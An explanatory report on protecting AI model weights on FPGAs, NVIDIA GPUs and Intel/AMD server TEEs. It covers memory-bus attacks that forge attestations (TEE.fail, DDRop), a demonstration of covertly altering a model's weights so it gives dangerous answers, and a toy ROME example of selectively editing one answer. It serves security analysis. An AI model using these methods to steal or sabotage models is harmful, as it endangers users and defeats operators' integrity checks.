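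The design is promising because it addresses the bare silicon at the back of the chip, which made the optical attacks possible. An attacker can't simply grind the cover away and switch the chip on to watch it decrypt its design. It is less clear how well the design would resist attacks that need no view of the transistors, such as the use of a network analyser through the power supply wires in the Chypnosis experiment. AMD has added a second kind of detector for sudden voltage changes, including simultaneous changes on two supply lines, which may help. It is also unclear how well the design would withstand cold, which affected the sensors that Dana and colleagues tested.

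Nobody outside AMD can test these claims yet. According to AMD's press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the first samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. Designers can start now on standard Versal chips with the same footprint and switch to the new chips later, but this doesn't help equipment that already contains a 7-Series chip.

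### When the enemy has the chip

In its 2 September bulletin, AMD tells customers to treat physical possession as "out-of-scope for bitstream-confidentiality guarantees" on the 7-Series. AMD says the attack requires specialised equipment and unrestricted access to the back of the die, which are outside the threat model for these chips.

This is a reasonable position for a commercial product. A chip in a telephone exchange in a locked building may never be attacked with a laser microscope, and clear limits help buyers more than a vague promise would. AMD's general security guidance says that any system will fail given enough time and money, and that customers share responsibility for protecting theirs.

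A weapon designer cannot adopt the same limits, because the Pentagon's anti-tamper directive requires programmes to plan for an enemy who has the equipment. If the chip's maker excludes attacks that require possession of the chip, the designer has to defend against them some other way. AMD does plan for some physical threats to its newer products, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists tapped memory wires and swapped cards among them. Encryption between chips can protect against those threats, but it does not hide a circuit from someone looking through the silicon.

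Giving every chip its own key only partly protects the fleet. Every drone of the same type decrypts its own file into the same design and loads the same model weights, so a successful attack on one drone reveals the design and weights used by all of them.

The designer can reduce that loss by storing less in the equipment. A drone might carry only the model it needs for one mission, or keep the key in memory that loses power on impact. But the Pentagon's standard is to delay attackers, and the published attacks suggest that the delay might be short. The 2017 optical analysis took less than two working weeks and did not require breaking the cipher. That may be long enough to protect a mission plan, but model weights and radar designs can stay in service for years.

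## NVIDIA's attestation of AI processors

Large AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, where the more likely adversary is whoever operates the server, rather than an enemy who has captured a weapon and the FPGA inside it. NVIDIA built attestation and confidential computing into its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell generation to protect a customer's model and data from the operator.

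NVIDIA publishes few details of how its attestation works, and much of the software is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They recorded the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, then compared them with the company's patents and open-source drivers.

### How the GPU starts

An H100 contains several small security processors, which start in a fixed order:

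1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) comes first. Its read-only code checks the signature on its firmware. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip checks that firmware too.
2. The NVIDIA driver, which runs on the CPU, sends the FSP the first piece of firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies the signature and lets the firmware run.
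3. This first piece loads the GSP's main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
4. The GSP starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts incoming data and erases memory.

The driver places the firmware in ordinary memory, which the server's operator can alter. That is safe because altered firmware fails the signature check.

The order comes from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, and the handover from the GSP to SEC2 happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. It is also unclear which processor produces the attestation, because NVIDIA named the FSP in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security, since an attacker would have to break into the GPU's trusted part to reach either one.

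### A signing key that depends on the firmware

Each GPU has a unique device identity key, burned into fuses on the chip during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives at start-up by mixing the fused secret with measurements of specific firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

Different firmware produces a different attestation key. An attacker who exploits a flaw in old firmware to steal its attestation key can't use that key to pose as the same GPU running updated firmware, because the verifier compares the firmware identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a mismatch as an error. Stealing the key fused into the GPU would be far worse, because the thief could certify any attestation key and the owner could not replace the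 fuses.

The verifier follows a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Role | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Holds the public half of the attestation key | GPU |
| Device identity | Identifies one particular GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | Vouches for the device identity certificate | Driver |
| Model | Connects the provisioner to the root | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's own certificate, which signs itself | The verifier's stored copy |

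The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it, since a corrupted driver could supply a false one.

The report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the measurements cover hardware settings, firmware, the state of the GPU during and after start-up, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto it. They do not cover the AI model, so a GPU running a sabotaged model can still produce a perfect report. Proving anything about the model requires a separate kind of attestation.

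### How the verifier reaches a decision

The verifier usually runs inside the customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. It works through these checks:

1. It checks the certificate chain.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the report and checks the signature and nonce.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads two matching files of reference values from another NVIDIA service. These files have their own signatures and certificate chains, which it also checks.
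5. It compares the measurements with the values that the files allow.

One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU. If everything passes, the customer can switch the GPU to a "ready" state and give it work.

The driver's version number appears in the report, but the GPU does not measure the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described loading a modified driver and finding that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on the GPU's report alone, because the driver negotiates the encryption keys. The customer therefore also needs a CPU attestation that covers the software in the virtual machine.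 Both reports must come from the same machine, because an attacker could otherwise use a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, as the TEE.fail attack did.

An untampered GPU can also fail attestation. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so the verifier reports a mismatch that looks like tampering. NVIDIA advises updating the driver.

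### Linking the GPU to a protected virtual machine

NVIDIA's protection requires a CPU with its own TEE, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's operator does not have. Data must then travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its expansion cards. The operator can monitor and alter the traffic on this connection.

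The driver and the GSP set up an encrypted session under SPDM, the protocol that also carries the attestation. They agree on a master secret and derive the session keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of these keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction of transfer for applications and one per direction for the operating system.

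To send model weights to the GPU, software in the virtual machine would encrypt them and put them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. A copy engine would then fetch the encrypted weights, check that nobody has altered them and decrypt them into a protected region of GPU memory. The virtual machine and the GPU also count messages, so the GPU rejects old data that the operator sends again.

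Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State point out that the weights are in plaintext inside the protected region. A firewall on the PCIe connection keeps the operator out by blocking outside access to the region. A 2026 performance study of Blackwell GPUs describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but it assumed NVIDIA's security rather than testing it, so the account by Gu and colleagues is more reliable on this point.

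A firewall cannot stop someone from opening the package and probing the memory chips inside. NVIDIA's threat model excludes that attack, which is difficult and likely to destroy the GPU. Like AMD's exclusion for the 7-Series, this exclusion suits a guarded data centre better than a vehicle that an enemy might capture. The protection also does not guarantee availability, since an operator can always switch the server off.

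Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connection. Hopper's multi-GPU mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext to save time. Blackwell adds NVLink encryption.

### What the tests on an H100 found

Gu and colleagues tested a single H100 in a server with AMD processors. They first acted as an operator trying to read the GPU's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings and status. Their program read the whole 16-megabyte register area four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads.

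| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides most of the registers. A reading of zero can mean that the firewall has blocked a register or that nothing exists at that address, which makes it harder for an attacker to map the GPU. But NVIDIA does not document what the 1,042 readable fields do. Some must stay readable so that the operator can manage the GPU, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain the purpose of every field.

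The researchers then examined the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves the headers in plaintext. An operator can see how many commands are waiting and how long each one is, and can sometimes infer its type. The markers that show which command to read next are also exposed. By changing them, an operator might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although the researchers did not demonstrate a successful attack.

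Other leaks were smaller. In 4,394 recorded transfers between the driver and the GSP, moving 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than moving 256 or fewer, so timing can reveal the rough size of a transfer even when its content is encrypted. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends signed instructions to SEC2 to erase that memory. The signature prevents anyone from changing the instructions, but SEC2 can't encrypt its replies, and an operator could tamper with the signal that an erasure has finished.

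None of these findings exposes model weights, but the researchers could not fully examine the route that weights take. Weights pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, and the parts of CUDA that move data and start calculations are closed-source. The researchers saw CUDA request the copy engines' keys, which suggests that it encrypts the data, but they call their account of the rest "reasoned speculation". The security processors' firmware is also closed-source. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the command headers.

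*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds some evidence that NVIDIA encrypts bulk data transfers in full. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the CPU, they counted 8.44 gibibytes passing through the decryption software. This does not show that the encryption has no flaws.

### What the protection costs on Blackwell

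Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs by running the same workloads with protection on and off. Most of the tests measured how many tokens (words or parts of words) the server's language models generated per second.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% fewer tokens |
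| Generating text, 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1 | About 1% fewer, at worst 6.5% |
| Generating text, 120-billion-parameter model that can't overlap its steps | 1 | 2–3% fewer |
| 229-billion-parameter model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% fewer |
| The same model and answers | 8 | About 3% fewer |
| The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% fewer |
| The same model, prompts of 32,768 tokens | 8 | No measurable loss |
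| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |

The largest loss, 34–39%, comes from how the serving software schedules its work. Normally the software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. With protection on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. At the heaviest load tested, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. Moving the copy to a separate software thread removes most of the loss, but the released versions did not yet include that change.

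Sending instructions to the GPU is also slower. Each task the CPU submits takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through the encrypted command channel. The widely used program vLLM submits about 185 tasks for each step of text generation, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds. In the test, a step grew from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, almost exactly as predicted. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of tasks once and submitting it as a single unit. In a synthetic test, that cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

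When several GPUs work together, encrypting NVLink, the connection between them, becomes the main cause of slowdown. It reduces the connection's speed by 10–18%, and software can't undo that reduction. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading a prompt, so encryption slows a short answer proportionally more than a long one. In training, the GPUs exchange a lot of data at every step.

Copying data from the CPU to the GPU was about 15 times slower with protection on. This delays loading a model but matters little once the model is running, because the weights stay in GPU memory. The tests covered one server and did not include the time needed for attestation or for starting the protected virtual machine. Spreading a model over several servers would be harder, because the protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card.

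For most text generation, the overhead is low enough that a defence agency would have little reason to leave the protection off, provided it can install the patched software.

### Attestation on a classified network

Many classified networks have no internet connection, but the verifier needs NVIDIA's online services for revocation checks and reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, even the local verifier, which does the comparisons on the customer's own machine, relies on these services. Intel offers an attestation service for its CPUs, but it is designed to use NVIDIA's remote service to verify the GPU.

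Connecting would also reveal information to NVIDIA. The company states that it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU that uses the service. Those records could show how many GPUs a secret installation has and where they are. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that customers would need an account and an access key from 15 August, which ties the requests to a named customer.

Reference values are the easier half of the problem. They are files that NVIDIA signs for particular firmware versions, and its *Configuration Guide* shows how to store them in a local folder. Someone can bring the files in on a disk, and the verifier can still check NVIDIA's signature.

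Checking revocation is harder because the response has to be recent. A sample response dated 11 September 2024 in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* expires 24 hours after it was issued. NVIDIA's software can keep a copy but discards it no later than the expiry time, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. A disconnected site that followed the same rule would need a new response delivered every day.

NVIDIA's product for such sites is Trust Outpost, a server on the customer's premises that stores revocation answers and reference values. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped systems, which have no outside network connection, and states that using it requires an agreement with NVIDIA. The page does not specify how often the stored data must be refreshed or what happens if an answer expires before the next delivery. In that case, the customer would have to choose between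 rejecting working GPUs and accepting old answers.

Suppose a site accepts old answers and updates its copy on the first of each month. On the third, NVIDIA learns that someone has extracted a GPU's identity key and revokes that GPU's certificate. A connected verifier would start rejecting the identity within about a day, but the disconnected site would accept it for four more weeks. The same delay applies when NVIDIA revokes the reference values for a flawed driver or VBIOS version, after which customers must switch to another version. A site with a stale copy would keep approving the revoked version, even if attackers knew how to exploit it.

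The site can close part of this gap by accepting only GPUs it has endorsed itself, so a key stolen from a GPU elsewhere won't work there. This does not protect against flawed firmware, since the site's own GPUs may be running it.

Instead of bringing the data in, staff could carry a GPU's report to a connected computer, check it there and bring back the result. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool says the tool can verify reports saved as files. But this method discloses the GPU's identity, and the result describes the GPU only as it was when it produced the report.

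### Relying on a foreign maker's root key

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful GPU the company designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. NVIDIA lists the H20 among the GPUs that support confidential computing, but an attestation could not have settled the dispute, because it would have shown that NVIDIA made the chip and approved its firmware, which nobody doubted.

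A Chinese buyer has to trust NVIDIA's keys for almost everything in the attestation report, because they determine which GPUs count as genuine, which firmware can run and which measurements the verifier accepts. If the US government forced NVIDIA to sign firmware with a hidden function and publish matching reference values, every check would still pass. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The Pentagon depends on the same keys, but it has a protection that a foreign buyer lacks because NVIDIA is an American company subject to American law.

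Even if the buyer added its own certificate chain, as DMTF's rules allow, it would still depend on NVIDIA, because the key and the measurements would come from NVIDIA's hardware.

Revocation also gives NVIDIA power over GPUs already in use. If it revoked the certificates of GPUs in a particular country, the chips could still calculate, but any system that releases a model's decryption key only after a successful attestation would stop working. A government worried about this might prefer to use an offline copy of the revocation data and accept that it will learn late about stolen keys.

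## TEE.fail: forged attestations from a cheap memory probe

NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on a second attestation, from the CPU that runs the customer's virtual machine. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC showed that they could forge the CPU's attestation. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, describes an interposer, a probe that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They built it for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

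The low price matters because companies that rely on TEEs had often dismissed such attacks as expensive laboratory work. Chuang and colleagues trace the usual estimate of about $170,000 to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), which studied the memory addresses a protected program uses. In 2025, Chuang's team saved money by recording the signals with outdated logic analysers not designed for the job. Their attack was also the first of its kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

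### Why repeated data give secrets away

A processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending them to the memory chips. On current Intel and AMD servers, the result depends on three things:

ciphertext = Enc(K, address, data)

K is a key inside the processor. Including the address makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But the formula has no input that changes with every write, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until K changes. Engineers call this deterministic encryption.

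Suppose a program processes a secret number two bits at a time. Each pair of bits selects one of four prepared values, which the program writes to a fixed address. The ciphertexts in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Secret bits | Selected value | Ciphertext at that address |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | 9C |
| 01 | B | 41 |
| 10 | C | E7 |
| 11 | D | 2A |

An observer who has worked out the table and sees E7, 2A, E7, 9C knows that the secret bits are 10 11 10 00, without knowing K or breaking the cipher. Even without the table, the observer can tell from the repeated E7 that the first and third choices were the same. If the encryption also used a counter that went up with every write, the four ciphertexts would look unrelated.

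Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), calls such a table a "ciphertext-to-plain-text dictionary" and says it works on low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. Model weights are harder to catalogue because one 16-byte block can hold many weights in an enormous number of combinations. Stolen keys are the greater danger to model weights.

Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the varying encryption and the protection against replayed data to protect up to a terabyte on servers, which a large AI model needs.

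### Recovering a signing key

Intel's attestation uses a signature scheme called ECDSA, whose software behaves much like the toy program. For each signature it picks a new secret number, k, and uses a few bits of k at a time to select values from a table. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × d) / k (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Everyone can see h, r, s and n. Anyone who also learns k can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

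d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

Chuang and colleagues therefore needed to watch only one signing operation to recover Intel's key. Constant-time signing code, whose running time doesn't depend on the key, doesn't protect against the probe because the selected values still travel to memory.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a hostile operator already has. Without it, the probe would miss much of the data, because the processor keeps much of it in on-chip caches that the probe can't see, and the probe watches only one of at least 16 memory channels.

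### Forged reports from a trusted machine

Intel sells two TEEs for servers: SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. For attestation, both rely on the same small Intel program, which holds the machine's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel issues a certificate for this key, and the key certifies a second key that signs the attestation reports.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from a machine that Intel rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then create their own signing key, certify it and sign any report they liked, on any computer, without using a TEE.

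A forged report passes all the verifier's usual checks, because the attacker copies the measurements from the reference values and signs each fresh nonce. If a model's owner then encrypts the model key with a public key from the report, the attacker has the matching private key and can decrypt the weights.

The team also tested the attack on working systems. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, uses TDX to keep transactions confidential. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. On Secret, a blockchain that uses SGX, the researchers extracted a key directly from one participant's protected memory, without forging an attestation, and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. Protecting Intel's attestation software alone would not have prevented this attack.

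The AMD result was narrower. On a Zen 5 server processor, the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" was switched on but didn't prevent this, because it only stops the server's own software from reading the ciphertext. The recovered keys belonged to an application, whereas Intel's attestation keys are themselves exposed because they pass through main memory, as *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out.

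### Borrowing a GPU's report

The researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. They did not extract any NVIDIA key.

This worked because NVIDIA's report doesn't tie the GPU to one virtual machine. Only the CPU's report shows that the software in the virtual machine can be trusted to request a report from the right GPU, and the attacker can forge the CPU's report.

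The team demonstrated this with dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running applications under TDX. They attacked two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that gives users access to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection.

A GPU report tied to one virtual machine would stop this kind of borrowing but would not protect the weights. The weights pass through the virtual machine before reaching the GPU, so an attacker with a forged CPU report can copy them there.

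### Tying a report to a connection and a place

The same problem affects ordinary network connections. Attested TLS adds an attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, so that a client can check that its connection ends inside a TEE. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of combining them. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

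Sakurai argues that the stronger versions of attested TLS fail only if a private key leaks. A report that includes the public key for a connection proves that the connection ends wherever the private key is. If an attacker has copied that key with a probe, the connection may end on their laptop.

A verifier therefore needs to know something about the machine's surroundings. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing attestations certify what code is running but not where. A server in a guarded building and an identical one in an attacker's basement produce equally valid reports.

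### WireTap, Battering RAM and the vendors' reply

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory appeared shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, read memory traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Battering RAM interfered with the traffic, using a device that behaves normally at first and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or restore old data. KU Leuven, the team's university, put the device's cost at under €50.

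| Attack | Memory | Method | Cost of equipment | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Listens | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

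Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations, and Intel says that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position. Rezabek and colleagues explain that the companies intend memory encryption to defeat someone who removes a memory module and reads it later, but not someone who inserts a device while the server is running.

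Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is. Those customers have misread the guarantee, but the mistake is easy to make because the industry promotes confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines.

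There was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory when The Hacker News reported the research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

### New attacks in 2026 and no hardware fix

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, because such a fix would require a redesigned encryption engine.

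That month another team published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an attack that needs neither a stolen key nor a dictionary. The team built a board that makes a memory module silently discard selected writes. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current. Earlier DDR5 probes had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but this board runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

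On TDX, the attack lets someone run a backdoored virtual machine and replace its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine. Intel's firmware then signs the false measurement with a genuine key. TDX's optional, stronger integrity mode doesn't stop this forgery.

A second attack works only in TDX's default mode. The researchers corrupted the settings of another customer's virtual machine, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching it into debug mode. They could then copy its memory unencrypted and restore the original settings. The virtual machine kept running, and its attestation status did not change.

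Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software can extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the key from that seed and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed could sign reports as if the chip were running newer, patched firmware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents another software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. This leaves key protections switched off and lets the attacker forge valid reports. A third attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

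Guards and locked racks don't stop these software attacks. An operator who relies on physical security against probes must still install AMD's security updates, and no update can replace a stolen seed.

### Lists of approved processors

After TEE.fail, some operators began to check who controls a machine as well as what it runs. The simplest method is a list of processors that the customer knows to be in safe places. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this with certificates:

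1. While the server is in a secure building, its owner checks the chipmaker's certificate and reads the processor's unique identifier from it.
2. The owner signs a certificate that contains this identifier.
3. A verifier later carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the processor in the report is the one in the owner's certificate.

In tests on a Google cloud server with TDX, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The check defeats an attacker who extracts a key from a server bought second-hand, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to a processor whose identifier is not on the list.

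Intel has its own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a standard format for them in an Internet draft, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The draft recommends short validity periods because the expiry date is the only built-in limit on an outdated endorsement, but Intel's software defaults to five years.

Rezabek and colleagues use the server's TPM instead. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation. The verifier then compares the start-up measurements in the two reports to see whether they come from the same machine. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that this method can also check the software beneath the virtual machine, which Intel's endorsement does not cover. However, the method requires cloud providers to give customers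 access to the TPM, and many don't. Attackers can also probe the connection to a separate TPM chip, a risk that the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) addresses.

None of these so-called location checks measures location. A list shows that someone vouched for a processor when they signed the certificate. If someone moves the server the next day, the certificate remains valid until it expires or the owner revokes it.

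The list of approved servers also fails if an attacker gets physical access to one of them even once. TEE.fail lets the attacker take the server's key and forge reports under its approved identity from anywhere, while with DDRop the false report comes from the approved server itself. Sakurai's design explicitly assumes that attackers have no physical access to the owner's machines.

### Three places to run a military model

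Processor lists suit a data centre that the Pentagon owns and guards, because the organisation that signs the list also controls physical access. The remaining attackers are insiders and suppliers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and tampered memory modules among the ways an interposer could get into a server. A guard at the entrance would not notice a modified module in a sealed delivery, so someone has to inspect the memory before installation.

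A key could also be stolen before the processor arrives. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod raises the possibility that a second-hand processor's previous owner extracted its key months or years earlier. Locking the rack afterwards would not help. Sakurai suggests that operators installing a server reset the identity data an attacker could abuse, for example with Intel's SGX Factory Reset.

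When the Pentagon uses a contractor's cloud, the contractor owns the building and is also a possible attacker. If the contractor signs the list of approved processors, the Pentagon is trusting the party it wanted the TEE to protect against. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain from attacking its own servers. That is plausible for a large company, but a bribed administrator would not bear those losses.

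The Pentagon could instead inspect the contractor's servers, seal them and sign the list itself. Intel's draft permits this because the signer of an endorsement doesn't have to be the owner. If endorsements expired after 30 days, inspectors would have to return every month. An insider could still install a probe between visits, so the seals would have to show whether someone had opened the server.

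A server at a forward base is the least protected because the enemy may capture it. Suppose it holds a targeting model and its processor is on the approved list. The enemy restarts it in a laboratory, extracts the provisioning key and asks headquarters for the latest version of the model. The request carries a valid report from an approved, fully updated machine, so headquarters sends the key to the model.

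To prevent this, headquarters has to revoke the server's certificate in time. Sakurai notes that an owner can revoke its own certificate faster than the chipmaker can act. A base that has gone silent may have been overrun or merely jammed, so headquarters should suspend the server as soon as contact is lost, until someone at the base confirms over a separate channel that the base is still in friendly hands. Revocation does not protect the model already on the server. That requires the anti-tamper measures that Intel and AMD leave out of their server TEEs.

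## Tampering that a start-up check misses

An attacker who cannot forge an attestation can instead change the model after an untampered server has passed one. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so later requests do not wait for another check.

Suppose a server passes attestation at 08:00 and loads a model into GPU memory. At 14:00, someone changes a few of the weights in that memory. Another attestation at 15:00 would still pass, even with new measurements, because the firmware is genuine and the GPU does not measure the model.

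Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware and hardware security checks, calls this an "integrity gap" between the file a server loaded and the state that produces its answers. In a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026), it says this state includes a model's adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise it) and system prompt (its standing instructions) as well as its weights, and that attackers could change any of them.

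### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration of such an attack, developed with NVIDIA. According to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the aim was to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. According to the article, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

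According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, the attacker first needs control of the server's data processing unit (DPU) or baseboard management controller (BMC). The DPU is a network card with its own processor, and the BMC is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators manage the server remotely. The server's relevant protections must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. Expansion cards can generally access memory without going through the main processor, so security software running on that processor may detect nothing unusual.

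Attackers can often reach BMCs. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and other makers. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) explains that some of these flaws let an attacker bypass the login. The company's scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. A classified data centre should not connect its BMCs to the internet, but a malicious administrator could still reach them from inside.

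Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target, ahead of the DPU and BMC. Geller also quotes a description of a subtler use of the attack, in which a model that writes software starts to weaken the checks on security certificates.

Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block the attack. These positions are compatible, because the attack works only when those protections are off. Both companies have a commercial interest in the matter. Eclypsium sells monitoring for this kind of hardware and has announced that it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium,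 2025).

### Changing one answer and leaving the rest alone

A sabotaged model that gave nonsense answers would soon attract attention. An attacker with write access to the weights can be more selective, using a published technique called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). One layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of numbers k, by a table of weights W. The attacker replaces the table with

W′ = W + u vᵀ

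where u and v are two lists of numbers that the attacker chooses. The layer's output then changes by u × (v · k). The factor v · k measures how far the input points in the direction of v.

Suppose that in a toy model, the input (1, 0) stands for Taiwan and (0, 1) for the weather. If v = (1, 0), then v · k is 1 for Taiwan and 0 for the weather, so the attacker has shifted the output about Taiwan by u and left the output about the weather unchanged. In a real model subjects overlap, so other answers may shift slightly, but a few routine test questions could easily fail to reveal the change.

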